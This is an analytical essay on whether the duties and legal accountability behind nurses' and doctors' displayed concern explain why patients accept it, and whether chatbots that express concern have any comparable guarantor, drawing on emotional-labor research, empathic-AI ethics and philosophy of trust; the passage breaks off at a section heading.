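# Role duties and accountability behind professionals' displayed concern, and whether AI systems have an equivalent

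## The claim and the terms it uses

Nurses, doctors and counselors show concern for the people they look after as part of their job, and patients rarely check whether they feel it. One explanation is that patients have little need to, because a professional who shows concern also has duties, and can lose a license or a lawsuit for neglecting a patient in trouble. Chatbots now express concern too, for example by telling people they are sorry to hear about a diagnosis. If duties are what make a professional's concern worth accepting, the question is who has those duties when a chatbot expresses concern.

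Suppose a nurse is near the end of a twelve-hour night shift. A man who had abdominal surgery two days ago looks grey and is breathing fast. She tells him, "I'm worried about you," though she feels very little apart from tiredness. She takes his pulse, temperature and blood pressure, sees that the readings are concerning, calls the doctor on duty, and writes the readings and the time of the call in his notes.

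Her words and tone are *displayed concern*, which covers any expression of care for someone, whatever the speaker feels. She has almost no *felt concern*, the worry that such words normally suggest. The check, the call and the note are *protective action*, meaning what a person in need should get beyond words. Each can occur without the others. A brusque nurse could protect the man by making the call without saying anything kind, while a nurse who lay awake worrying about him would leave him in danger if she never rang the doctor.

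(The tired nurse's sentence is also less false than it looks. "I'm worried about you" can report an emotion, or it can report a judgment that the patient is getting worse, and she does hold the judgment.)

People can also feel concern and fail to show it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model playing someone with a trouble such as a lost job or a death in the family. Participants said they felt empathy but often failed to express it, instead giving unsolicited advice or talking about themselves. How empathic they rated themselves was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. Of those who got brief feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% reliably improved, compared with 2.9% of those who got none. Another language model scored the messages and no one was in real distress,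 so the result concerns little beyond wording. Still, it suggests that people can quickly learn to display concern. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that a very good simulation of empathy could sometimes help people more than real empathy that is badly expressed.

### Emotional labor

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the usual term for the nurse's effort, emotional labor. *The managed heart* (Hochschild, 2012), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors first published in 1983, defines it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", done for a wage. In *surface acting*, the worker shows others an emotion she knows she does not have. In *deep acting*, she works on herself until she feels it. One of Hochschild's students noticed that he was less upset about a close friend's breakdown than he thought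 he should be, so he deliberately pictured the friend in the hospital. The nurse on the night shift is surface acting. She would have been deep acting if she had imagined the man's family getting a phone call and had begun to worry in earnest.

Hochschild was mostly concerned with how this work harms the people who do it, while the nursing ethicist Louise de Raeve has defended managed emotion in nurses. The part of the book relevant here is about enforcement. In 1982 six Winn-Dixie supermarkets in Florida pinned dollar bills to their cashiers' uniforms, and a customer who did not get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you was supposed to get a dollar. The penalty was for failing to make the display itself. Hochschild points out that doctors and social workers, by contrast, have no emotion supervisor beside them and manage their own displays according to professional norms and clients'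 expectations. The heavier penalties in their work depend on what they do for the patient or client.

The best-known figure for how many nurses show feelings they don't have comes from the Royal College of Nursing, the British nurses' union and professional body. In *Employment Survey 2019*, McIlroy (2019) put two new questions about emotion to the College's members, who include health care support workers and students as well as registered nurses. Of the 8,274 who answered the question on surface acting, 34.1% said they regularly showed feelings at work that differed from what they felt, and 17.9% said they always did, for a total of 52%. Only 13% said they never or rarely did. Deep acting was less common: 31% said they regularly or always worked hard to feel the emotions the job required.

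The question behind the 52% covers any mismatch between what nurses feel and what they show, so the figure is not the share who fake concern. Many of the comments that McIlroy prints describe people hiding stress. One agency nurse wrote that she did not have to work at feeling for her patients, but did work at setting aside her own troubles. A student came closer to the night-shift case, describing a "customer service" face for the days when compassion ran out. The survey shows that nurses often manage the expression patients see, but it doesn't measure how often they do so without feeling concern.

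### What enforces the action

A *role duty* is an obligation someone has because of the position they hold, regardless of how they feel. The nurse has to respond to the man's breathing because she is his nurse. Much of the enforcement of such duties comes from three legal institutions.

Licensing means the state lets only people on an official register practice a profession or use its title. The body that keeps the register sets the entry requirements, hears complaints, and can suspend or remove a member.

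Negligence liability lets a patient claim compensation from a practitioner who owed them care, fell below the standard of care and so caused them harm. The *standard of care* is the level of skill and attention that the law requires of a competent practitioner in the circumstances.

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own. It applies to people entrusted with power over someone else, such as a trustee looking after a child's inheritance. Courts in different countries disagree about how far it applies to doctors.

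If the nurse had spoken kindly and then gone home without checking the man, her regulator could have disciplined her, and he could have sued if he had come to harm. Since she checked and called, none of these institutions has grounds to act against her, however little concern she felt. Britain's nursing code tells nurses to be kind and compassionate, but a regulator can judge this only by what nurses say and do.

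In this report, *backing* means the duties and sanctions that make protective action likely to follow displayed concern. A *guarantor* is a person or body that is accountable when that action does not follow, and that a court or regulator can force to pay or to stop.

### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument runs:

1. People accept professionals' displayed concern without checking whether the professional feels it.
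2. This is reasonable, because enforceable duties tie the display to protective action.
3. Displays of concern by AI systems have no comparable backing.
4. So acceptance should not carry over to AI systems unless someone supplies a guarantor.

"Accept" has to mean "rely on", not just "find soothing". The man accepts the nurse's concern when he admits to the pain he had been playing down and stops wondering whether to ring his daughter for help. This reliance could hurt him if no help followed.

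Line 4 is the conclusion, numbered with the premises because people can dispute it separately. As written, it does not quite follow, because premise 2 names one thing that makes acceptance reasonable, while the conclusion needs it to be the only thing, or at least the only thing available in the case of AI. A friend's concern has no enforceable duty behind it, yet nobody thinks it foolish to rely on a friend. The friend's feeling makes that reliance reasonable, which is presumably why people mind so much whether a friend means it. A track record might also make reliance reasonable. If testers found that a chatbot put every suicidal user in touch with a human within a minute, users would have some reason to rely on it even if nobody answered for the failures.

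So the argument also needs the premises that AI systems lack felt concern, or that nobody can verify it, and that a track record is not enough. Many users already accept the premise about feeling. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as a programmed imitation. The premise about track records is harder to defend. A defender could reply that a company can change its model next month, and that a guarantor gives the company a reason to keep the record good. That seems right, but it only shows that a guarantor is valuable, which falls short of showing that one is necessary.

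### Why people do accept, and whether they may

Premises 1 and 2 can each be read descriptively or normatively. The descriptive reading is that people accept professional concern without checking it, and do so because they sense that duties stand behind it. The normative reading is that people are entitled to accept it without checking, because those duties make protective action likely.

In *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, the bioethicist Karola Kreitmair (2025) makes the same distinction in a different argument. She holds that patients have a justified expectation of recognition, by which she means that the clinician regards them as fellow subjects whose reasons count. She grants in a note that some patients may have no such expectation, but claims that those who do are justified in having it.

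Either reading can be true without the other. A patient who has never heard of a nursing board may trust a nurse because of her uniform and steady voice. The descriptive premise is then false of him, but his reliance may still be reasonable, much as deposit insurance protects savers who don't know it exists. Conversely, patients might count on a complaints system that hardly ever acts.

Since the conclusion says what people *should* do, it depends on the normative reading. The descriptive reading only predicts that people will rely on a chatbot less once they learn that nobody answers for it. Much of the possible evidence is therefore less decisive than it first appears. For example, a survey in which patients never mentioned licensing would weaken the descriptive reading but not the normative one.

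### What would count against each premise

Hochschild's own work is awkward for premise 1 but doesn't refute it. Customers, Hochschild writes, "mentally subtract" the part of a smile that they put down to company policy, and keep what seems meant for them. She also reports a day-care provider who was only a little sorry that a child was leaving, and who realized that the child's mother had wanted her to feel upset. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* assumed that people can see whether someone has empathy or is feigning it. But a patient can notice that a smile is forced and still rely on the professional's advice by taking the tablets. To damage the premise, evidence would have to show patients probing for sincerity before they confide, or behaving differently once they find out that the concern was an act.

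Premise 2, read descriptively, would be weaker if acceptance did not vary with accountability. A possible early example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's therapist program of the 1960s. According to Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, it gave people a compelling illusion of empathy even though they knew it was simple pattern-matching. ELIZA had no duties of any kind. But being moved by a program is a weaker form of acceptance than relying on it, so the example is at most suggestive.

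Kerasidou (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*, accepts that rules protect patients from negligence, but holds that some risk remains and that only belief in the clinician's skill and good will justifies accepting it. If she is right, premise 2 is wrong about what justifies patients in relying on clinicians. How far her account conflicts with the night-shift case depends on what good will is. If it is a settled readiness to help, a nurse who feels little during a shift could still have it.

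Two other kinds of evidence could count against the normative reading. Evidence could show that enforcement is so patchy that duties barely affect what clinicians do, or that felt concern leads professionals to notice things their duties don't cover. For *The business of care*, Johnson (2015) interviewed twelve care workers at a private residential home in the south of England, where the company handbook called its staff "born to care". Workers who saw caring as part of their nature put up with low pay because of it, but Johnson found that the same attitude helped them notice when the residents' interests clashed with the employer's finances, and take the residents' side. The study covers only one home, but if the pattern is general, patients have a reason to care whether professionals feel concern, even when those professionals are licensed.

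The obvious counterevidence to premise 3 would be a company that must already answer for its chatbot when it expresses concern and no action follows. Writers on the subject tend to assume that no such company exists. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people using chatbots as informal mental health support without the accountability mechanisms of professional care. A chaplain quoted in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) thought that chatbots cannot take responsibility for their conversations because they cannot genuinely care. The argument here separates responsibility from feeling, since a company could take responsibility for a program that feels nothing. On clinical AI, Kerasidou finds it unclear whether the developer, the data provider, the health system or the clinician should answer for a mistake, which is a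 weaker claim than saying that nobody should.

The word "comparable" in premise 3 also needs care, because human professionals do not have the same backing in every setting. In one much-cited experiment, health professionals compared chatbot answers with physicians' answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reuses those answers and cautions that the physicians were writing anonymously to strangers, outside the accountable relationship they have with their own patients. A doctor posting on such a forum is in something like the chatbot's position. Premise 3 therefore compares a patient's relationship with a professional to a user's relationship with a chatbot, and the latter might count as professional if the chatbot works under a named clinician.

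The conclusion can be challenged as too strict or too lenient. It is too strict if a system's track record can justify relying on it without a guarantor. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reaches nearly the same conclusion. It allows a system to acknowledge distress without posing as a feeling clinician, but requires a responsible professional to stay identifiable when advice calls for clinical judgment. Kreitmair would consider even this too lenient for most clinical encounters. She holds that recognition has to come from a conscious subject who is free to withhold it, so no insurer or supervising doctor can supply it on a chatbot's behalf.

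## Whether professional concern has to be felt

If patients can reasonably accept only concern that someone feels, duties cannot make unfelt concern acceptable, as the argument claims they can. The tired nurse would be failing the man even as she rang the doctor, and no guarantor could make up for what a chatbot lacks. Nursing ethicists have debated the same question about nurses.

### De Raeve's defense of managed emotion

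In *The Modification of Emotional Responses* (2002), Louise de Raeve argues that emotional labor does not make nurse-patient relationships inherently untrustworthy. She is answering an objection suggested by Hochschild's account of emotional labor, that if nurses produce warmth for a wage, the warmth is inauthentic and patients should not trust a relationship built on it. De Raeve grants that there are legitimate grounds for concern and that these relationships may be untrustworthy. Her defense relies on the idea that they may need different tests of authenticity from ordinary social relationships.

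Hospital visits show how the tests for friends and professionals might differ. A friend who visited only because someone had put her on a rota would be disappointing, since people expect friends to come out of affection. A nurse who comes because she is on the rota misleads nobody, because the patient knows that she is paid and would have been just as kind to anyone else in that bed.

*Authenticity and occupational emotions* suggests one possible test for professionals. Roughly, a worker can manage emotions authentically if the commitments built into the role fit her other beliefs and values and her working conditions are decent. The tired nurse can pass because she believes that the man's recovery matters, so her worried tone expresses something she would stand by. A supermarket cashier who thinks the compulsory thank-you is silly would fail.

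De Raeve also considered deep acting as a model for how nurses should manage their emotions, and rejected it. A likely reason appears in her earlier thesis, *Nursing with integrity* (De Raeve, 1999), where she argued that caring *for* patients is closely connected to caring *about* them, and that nurses in lasting relationships with patients need to do both. Deep acting aims instead to produce the emotion that the job calls for. A nurse who makes herself worry by picturing the man's family getting a phone call is attending to her own state, and the technique could work even if she did not much care what happened to him.

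*Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005) gives doctors the opposite advice. It recommends deep acting, in which they generate the right emotional and cognitive reactions before and during a conversation. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a doctor who tries to work out how things look to the patient is at least thinking about the patient.

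De Raeve therefore only partly supports the view that feeling is irrelevant. Felt concern can be an emotion, which comes and goes during a shift, or an attitude, which persists when the nurse is too tired to feel much. Her defense of managed emotion applies to a nurse who temporarily lacks the emotion, but she still holds that nurses need the attitude to help keep their work acceptable and not negligent. If she is right, the duties and accountability behind displayed concern partly depend on nurses caring about patients and could not simply replace that care.

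### An indifferent nurse and a loving one

Imagine two other nurses on the man's ward. One is indifferent to her patients, and if he died she would think mainly of the paperwork. But she never misses a warning sign, and she says "I'm worried about you" convincingly because she has learned that this gets patients to admit to pain. The other nurse loves her patients. She sits with the man and holds his hand, but she mistakes his grey color for exhaustion and his fast breathing for fear, which she is good at soothing.

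The man has reason to accept the indifferent nurse's concern, because if he relies on her, a doctor comes. If he relies on the loving nurse, he stops wondering whether to ring his daughter and gets sicker, though the nurse keeps him company. Her sincerity adds to the danger because it makes her reassurance easier to believe.

So felt concern is not enough to make reliance reasonable, and in this example it isn't necessary either. But the indifferent nurse never misses anything only because the example is set up that way. A real hospital would have to explain what keeps her careful at five in the morning with nobody watching. De Raeve's answer is that caring about patients is much of what keeps nurses careful. Johnson's interviews with care workers offer some support, since the workers noticed when their employer's finances conflicted with residents' interests.

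*‘What Nursing’s All About’* (Hope, 2018) recounts the British debate that followed the 2013 Francis report on poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. Some commentators said that nurses lacked the right values. Others offered a rival explanation, blaming managers' targets or workloads so heavy that nurses failed to notice suffering. If workload was the main cause, more loving nurses would have missed much of the same suffering, and better staffing would have done more good. De Raeve's claim is plausible, but it needs evidence that a conceptual argument cannot provide.

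A nurse who reliably performs every duty but feels no concern may still fall short of what patients expect. Risberg and Nortvedt, in *Professional Moral Reasoning and (lack of) Empathy*, accept that a nurse can give care by protocol, with no grasp of how the patient feels, and not be morally to blame, but they say most people would feel poorly treated. They use the philosopher Tim Dare's explanation that a role carries informal expectations as well as formal duties. For example, people understand the complaint "he was never really a father to me" even when the father paid for food and clothes.

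Risberg and Nortvedt use "empathy" to mean a deliberate effort to imagine being in another person's situation, which need not involve sharing the feeling. They think a professional can reach the right moral judgment without empathy, but that her reasoning will be defective. This defect can affect the patient. Suppose the surgeon can operate tonight or in the morning, and the patient badly wants to see his daughter first. His pulse and temperature will not show this, and a nurse who never imagines his position may not realize there is anything to ask. She could still learn to ask, which would not require her to feel anything.

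Many nurses would object to a colleague who showed concern without feeling it. Hope interviewed nurses of every grade on a single medical unit in a Scottish hospital, and most thought the work required in-built compassion, which they doubted courses could teach. They were generally ambivalent about claiming professional status because it seemed to contradict the idea that caring comes from within and reflects sincere concern. McIlroy's findings on deep acting are consistent with these views.

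These findings show what nurses believe their job includes, not what patients need. Hope also attributes the belief to the prestige and personal validation that the caring ideal gives nurses in a job whose professional rewards are unclear. Hope suggests that if everyone thinks of care as a gift that nurses have, it becomes harder to treat care as something institutions must provide.

### The argument that care needs real empathy

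The philosophers and psychologists who object to empathic AI mostly have machines in mind, but their arguments apply to the indifferent nurse too. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, hold that such AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining, with one's own emotions as a guide, what a particular moment is like for a particular patient.
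2. Patients do better when they experience this empathy from a clinician as it happens.
3. It depends on resonating with the patient's emotions, and on attention directed by a wish to help.
4. AI systems have no such wish and do not resonate with anyone. They can only represent a patient's situation and draw inferences from it.
5. So AI cannot provide empathic care, and presenting an imitation as empathy is wrong.

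They cite three kinds of benefit for the second step. First, patients drop hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest of the story only if the doctor seems to grasp that the hint matters. Second, patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, and trust in the physician is the best predictor of whether they follow them. That trust depends heavily on whether the physician seems genuinely worried at worrying moments. Third, cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis sought treatment and support groups more actively afterwards.

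All of this evidence concerns what patients perceive, so a good enough actor could get the same results. Montemayor and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that the person giving empathy needs no special conscious feeling, and that the patient benefits because the clinician attentively follows the patient's emotional shifts. This view would fully excuse the tired nurse, and it might also excuse the indifferent nurse if she follows the man's reactions closely enough.

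They could reply that nobody keeps up such attention for long without being moved. Medical students and tutors interviewed for *Empathy in Medical Education* had a related worry that empathy based only on understanding can seem insincere, especially when doctors recite stock phrases. But reciting stock phrases is poor acting, so we can infer little from its failure about someone who acts well.

Montemayor and colleagues conclude from the third and fourth steps that a system without a wish to help can care for people only by accident. This seems wrong as stated. A smoke alarm has no wish to save anyone, but it isn't luck when it goes off in a fire. A stronger objection is that a smoke alarm is useless against a gas leak, whereas someone who wants the patient to recover has a reason to go beyond the procedure when it doesn't fit. But how well a machine can cope in such cases has to be tested,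 so it is an odd basis for an objection that is supposed to hold in principle.

The moral half of the argument does not depend on any of this. People with dementia might mistake simulated empathy for real empathy, which Montemayor and colleagues consider a serious failure of respect. For competent adults who know what they are using, they could accept an AI system that works like a "smart journal" and gives people feedback on their emotions, so long as nobody calls it empathy. They fear that health systems short of money will use the word to lower expectations, until people no longer think that someone who is suffering should get a human response. That could happen even if each patient liked the software. A legal duty to keep human staff available would help prevent it, so this kind of backing would protect felt concern.

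The protocol for *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. By this definition, the indifferent nurse has empathy, and a chatbot plausibly does too. Requiring AI to feel would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than clinicians apply to each other. But the definition may be too weak. *Empathy in patient care* also requires a genuine interest in the patient that validates the suffering and goes beyond a commitment to heal. The indifferent nurse can at best imitate that interest.

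### What a costly response tells the patient

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) attributes the value of empathy to the effort it takes. She argues that an AI response takes no effort, and so gives the recipient no sign that they are uniquely important. Her argument's premises are that empathizing takes effort and that people ration it, so a person who makes the effort for someone shows that they matter to them.

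Perry's more recent *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well once it takes little effort or is automated. In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) described experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder had made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

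But professionals can put effort into showing concern they don't feel. A tired nurse who manages a kind sentence after twelve hours is making more effort than a colleague who finds kindness easy. If patients value the effort, surface acting can give them some of what they want.

The claim about prediction also supports the case for backing more than it first appears to. A friend's sympathy is a sign that she will probably turn up again next week, but the nurse's sympathy is a much weaker sign for the man, because her shift is nearly over and she may never see him again. Someone is likely to check him an hour later because the nurse who takes over has a role duty to do so. Perry's account explains why people mind so much whether a friend's sympathy is sincere, and gives a reason to think they need to mind less about a nurse's.

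Being uniquely important to someone is harder to replace, since a nurse owes the same duties to every patient on the ward. But patients probably can't ask for it, because a nurse who called the doctor faster for the patients she liked best would be doing her job badly.

### What Kreitmair adds

Kreitmair's argument is harder to answer because it does not require the nurse to feel emotion. She starts from trust, care, honesty and respect for a patient's choices, which most people accept as essential to good medicine. She argues that these require patient and clinician to recognize each other as subjects. The idea comes from Hegel, who imagined a lord demanding recognition from a bondsman. The lord gets nothing of value because the bondsman is not free to refuse. Kreitmair holds that recognition must be voluntary, conscious and mutual. In her view, chatbots meet none of these conditions, so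 most clinical encounters with them are inadequate.

Kreitmair illustrates the difference with an invented patient, Mrs. Miller, who has chest pains and has fainted twice. Mrs. Miller wants to put off a heart test because she is flying out the next day to help her son with a new baby. Her doctor advises against waiting but gives weight to her wish to help her son. Kreitmair contrasts this with Linda, an AI caller sold by Hippocratic AI. In a demonstration, Linda asks an actor playing a discharged heart patient friendly questions about his grandchildren and his dog's breed, though nobody at the other end of the call cares about the answers, and then moves on to his medications.

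Recognition does not require shared feeling. Kreitmair's example is a professor who gives a heartbroken student more time for an essay without feeling heartbroken herself. The indifferent nurse could therefore recognize the man, but she would have to treat his wish to see his daughter as a reason to act. She could do that out of respect, without affection. If she treats him only as a source of readings, she fails him even though he survives.

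If recognition must be voluntary, can a nurse's recognition still have value when the law compels much of what she does? Kreitmair does not discuss this. It can, because regulators and courts can compel only conduct, such as the check, the call and a civil manner. They cannot compel her to regard the patient as someone whose reasons count. Legal and regulatory backing therefore leaves her free to give recognition but cannot ensure that she does.

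Kreitmair is least convincing about patients who have nobody else to talk to. She replies that staff shortages do not force health systems to provide inadequate encounters, and she leaves the shortages for others to solve. That is a fair point to make to hospital managers, but it does not help someone deciding whether to type to a chatbot at three in the morning, when an inadequate encounter may be the best one available.

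### Whether the effect on the recipient is enough

Halpern, Montemayor, Fairweather and Perry wrote the letter *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* with six others (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). The earlier work of these four gives several reasons to say that it does matter. But the answer depends on what one wants the empathy for, and if it is for comfort, the missing feeling may matter very little.

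Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues make the opposing case in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They set aside whether AI can really empathize and argue that its expressions of empathy can leave people feeling understood and cared for, whatever produces them. People who confide in a chatbot feel as good afterwards as people who confide in a person. Chatbots also don't get tired, and in the researchers' informal tests ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups. However, *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate text as less empathic when they think a machine wrote it.

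Inzlicht and colleagues also cite evidence that people are often more willing to disclose personal information to virtual agents than to humans, because they worry less about being judged. This challenges the claim by Montemayor and colleagues that patients open up when they sense a doctor's emotional attunement. Someone ashamed of their drinking may tell a machine about it because nobody is there to react. Kreitmair acknowledges such patients but argues that a counselor's acceptance is valuable because the counselor could have disapproved. Both can be right, since people may disclose a secret sooner to a machine even if only a counselor can know it and accept them anyway.

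The two nurses show that the recipient's feelings are not a sufficient measure of professional concern. The loving nurse's patient felt thoroughly cared for that night, but she was not an excellent nurse. If the benefit lay only in how the recipient feels, felt concern would look optional, but so would backing, because a comforting sentence is just as comforting when no one has a duty to act on it.

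Comfort is a poor guide to whether someone is safe, and it can make them less safe, because a person who feels looked after may stop looking for help. Inzlicht and colleagues say that companies must tell users what they are talking to, and warn that empathic AI could manipulate people in its makers' interests or encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. But they do not say who has to prevent these harms or answer for them. That leaves people unprotected when they need more than comfort, such as when someone mentions chest pain during a conversation about loneliness. Their case is strong when someone only wants to complain about a bad day.

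The system's purpose partly determines how much a user needs beyond comfort. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) distinguish systems that answer medical questions, assistants that remind and encourage older or disabled people, and systems meant to provide care, as in therapy or treatment for long-term illness. The last group is the only one for which they describe it as essential that patients feel truly cared for. But patients can feel cared for when they are not, and a designer who aims only to produce the feeling has no reason to correct the mistake.

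### What duties can replace

Duties can protect patients in many of the ways that felt concern does. A patient who is having trouble breathing needs someone to notice and fetch a doctor, whatever her motive. Duties may be more reliable than feeling over time, because a nurse who loves a patient can't pass that love on to the next shift, but she can hand over his notes and the responsibility for checking him.

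Recognition is different because an institution can require only part of it. A hospital can require its staff to ask patients what they want and to record the answers, which makes staff less likely to treat a patient as a set of readings. The rest has to come from whoever is asking. Human professionals can usually supply it, because even a nurse who feels nothing for a patient can take his reasons seriously. If Kreitmair is right about what recognition requires, no duty imposed on a company could make its chatbot supply it, although such a duty could still make the chatbot safer.

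Being cared about is even further from anything a court could order. In many encounters, patients can do without it. Few people would mind learning that the anesthetist they met for ten minutes had no particular feelings about them, provided she watched the monitors. De Raeve limited her claim to lasting relationships, which seems right. For someone who spends two years in a care home or in therapy, being cared about may be a large part of what makes the experience worthwhile. Likewise, the chatbot users with the most at stake are those who keep coming back, including the people Inzlicht and colleagues describe who regard their Replika companions as boyfriends or girlfriends. A company could accept every duty a hospital has and still not give those users someone who cares about them.

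## Trusting a role rather than a person

A patient who counts on an indifferent nurse to fetch a doctor is counting on her role, since he would expect the same of whoever was on duty. Philosophers disagree about whether this is trust. The answer matters because people can fairly complain about someone who betrays their trust, but not about someone whose behavior they merely predicted wrongly.

### Reliance and commitment

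Philosophers usually trace the distinction between trust and reliance to Annette Baier's 1986 paper "Trust and Antitrust". To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do what one needs. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, and are annoyed if it falls down. Trust involves reliance too, but people whose trust was misplaced may feel betrayed and demand that the other person account for what happened (Lewendon-Evans 2020, in a review of *How To Be Trustworthy*).

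Baier herself thought that trusting someone means relying on her goodwill. If so, patients can rely on the indifferent nurse but can't trust her. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, who wrote *How To Be Trustworthy*, rejected this view. On her account, the man trusts the nurse to check on him if he believes she has a commitment to do so and relies on her to meet it. He distrusts her if he believes she has the commitment but doesn't rely on her to meet it.

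The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives one of Hawley's examples. Someone regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and a colleague gets used to eating the rest. If she gets the quantity right one day, the colleague goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because she never committed to feeding anyone.

Hawley argues against the view that trust depends on goodwill by looking at distrust. A person who lies and cheats to get what she wants deserves distrust even if she bears nobody ill will. An honorable person who campaigns openly to have a criminal imprisoned bears him ill will, but he has no reason to distrust her, because she is honest about it. So motives don't determine whether distrust is appropriate. A defender of the goodwill view could reply that trust and distrust have different conditions. Hawley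 thought that a theory of trust should explain both, and hers does so with a single idea.

Commitment here means a social fact, not a state of mind. Someone who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to go is still committed, and her friend may fairly be annoyed. Commitments can also be unspoken, and they can come with a role. This account fits professionals, who take on many of their commitments in public. A nurse joins a register, accepts its code and takes over a list of patients at the start of her shift. The man can know what she is committed to without knowing her, and she remains committed when she is too tired to feel anything.

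What a nurse says can add to what her patient is entitled to expect of her. When she tells him "I'm worried about you," she isn't making a promise, but she indicates that she has noticed a problem and will deal with it. If she then did nothing, he would have a legitimate complaint, even if her worry was sincere. The same words from a stranger on a bus would commit the speaker to very little.

Hawley also thought it untrustworthy to make commitments one can't meet. A nurse who says "I'll make sure you're all right" ten minutes before her shift ends has made a promise she can't keep, even if she means it warmly. Displayed concern can therefore make a professional less trustworthy by leading patients to expect more than she can do.

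Patients can also expect too much without any encouragement. Hawley (2015), in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor*, argues that healthy trust and distrust require a good understanding of which expectations are reasonable. She draws on studies of defensive medicine, decisions about resuscitation, and biobanks, which store tissue samples for research. A family might expect doctors to try to restart a dying man's heart whenever it stops, and feel betrayed if the doctors decide against it because it would only prolong his death. If the doctors' commitment was to act in his interests, they have kept it, though they may still be at fault for letting the family expect resuscitation.

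### Why a commitment is not enough

The philosopher Jonathan Tallant thinks Hawley's definitions misclassify some cases. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), he describes Hilary, who knows that an online shop has promised delivery by Christmas and is sure it will deliver. She buys from a local shop anyway, because she likes to support local businesses. Hilary clearly doesn't distrust the online shop, but Hawley's definition implies that she does, because she recognizes its commitment and doesn't rely on it. Tallant proposes that people distrust someone only if they decline to rely on her because they doubt her reliability, and that they can trust someone they never call on.

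*Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) presents a harder case. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner when a friend texts her that the company has a terrible record of delivering on time. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she waits and hopes. She still believes the company has a commitment to deliver and still relies on it, but she no longer trusts it.

Hawley could reply that Elizabeth may have stopped relying on the company, because Hawley accepted a definition on which nobody relies on a person to do something while believing outright that the person won't do it. That reply is only partial, because Tallant also describes a gambler who stakes the last of his money on a runner sincerely committed to winning. The gambler knows that the runner will very probably lose, and relies on him without trusting him to win.

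Tallant proposes instead that trusting someone to do something means believing that they ought to do it and would do it if called on. He uses "ought" broadly, to cover both a person who ought to keep a promise and a sound ladder that ought to hold your weight.

Many hospital patients are in Elizabeth's position. A man on a badly understaffed ward relies on the nurses to answer his bell because he has nobody else. He knows they are committed to answering it but may not trust them to come. Their role gives him good reason to believe they ought to come, but much less reason to believe they will. Premise 2, which bases acceptance on enforceable duties, requires reasons for both beliefs.

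### How people come to trust strangers

*Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) describes three sources of trust distinguished by the sociologist Lynne Zucker. The first is past dealings, whether known first-hand or by reputation. The second is shared characteristics, such as family background or ethnicity, which lead people to expect to understand each other. The third is institutions, including professional membership and legal regulation. The man might trust the nurse because she looked after him last year, because she comes from his home town, or because the hospital employs only registered nurses. If he has never met her and they have nothing in common, only her registration gives him a reason to trust her.

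Zucker argued that institutions became more necessary in the United States between 1840 and 1920, as immigration and internal migration left more people dealing with strangers. In her account, institutions create trust mainly by giving people shared expectations, and punishment is secondary. Möllering gives the example of parents who send a child to school each morning without worrying, because leaving the child with bus drivers and teachers is part of their routine.

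Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, give enforcement more weight. They compare institutions to a third party who guarantees a deal. They think contract law works best when neither business mentions it but both are vaguely aware that sanctions exist. If both know that contracts are generally unenforceable, legal rules are unlikely to create much trust. These papers are theoretical and may be explaining different things. Routine could explain why the man never thinks of questioning the nurse, and enforcement could explain why this seldom harms him.

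Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist who wrote about doctors in the 1950s, began with the patient's dependence. *Trust in Professions* (di Luzio, 2004) summarizes his view that clients need help, lack the technical knowledge to judge it, and are too emotionally involved to be detached. They must also reveal things that people usually tell only family and friends. Parsons thought that outsiders could not control professional work because its results are too uncertain, since a patient may die even after perfect treatment. The control therefore had to come from the role itself, which requires professionals to put the public welfare before their own interests and to remain "affectively neutral". On this model, a nurse must commit herself fully to a patient's case, but she doesn't need any particular feelings about the patient.

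Parsons supports the idea that people can trust a role, but his view is an imperfect fit for premise 2 because he doubted that outside sanctions could make a role trustworthy. The sociologists Everett Hughes and Eliot Freidson focused more on how professions come to be trusted. Hughes held that clients' trust rests on a general belief that only the profession has the knowledge to solve certain problems. Freidson added that a profession can keep its dominant position only if it makes its members' trustworthiness credible. If they are right, a patient's confidence in doctors may partly reflect the profession's success in promoting itself, which makes that confidence weaker evidence that a particular doctor will act.

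### Who guards the guardians

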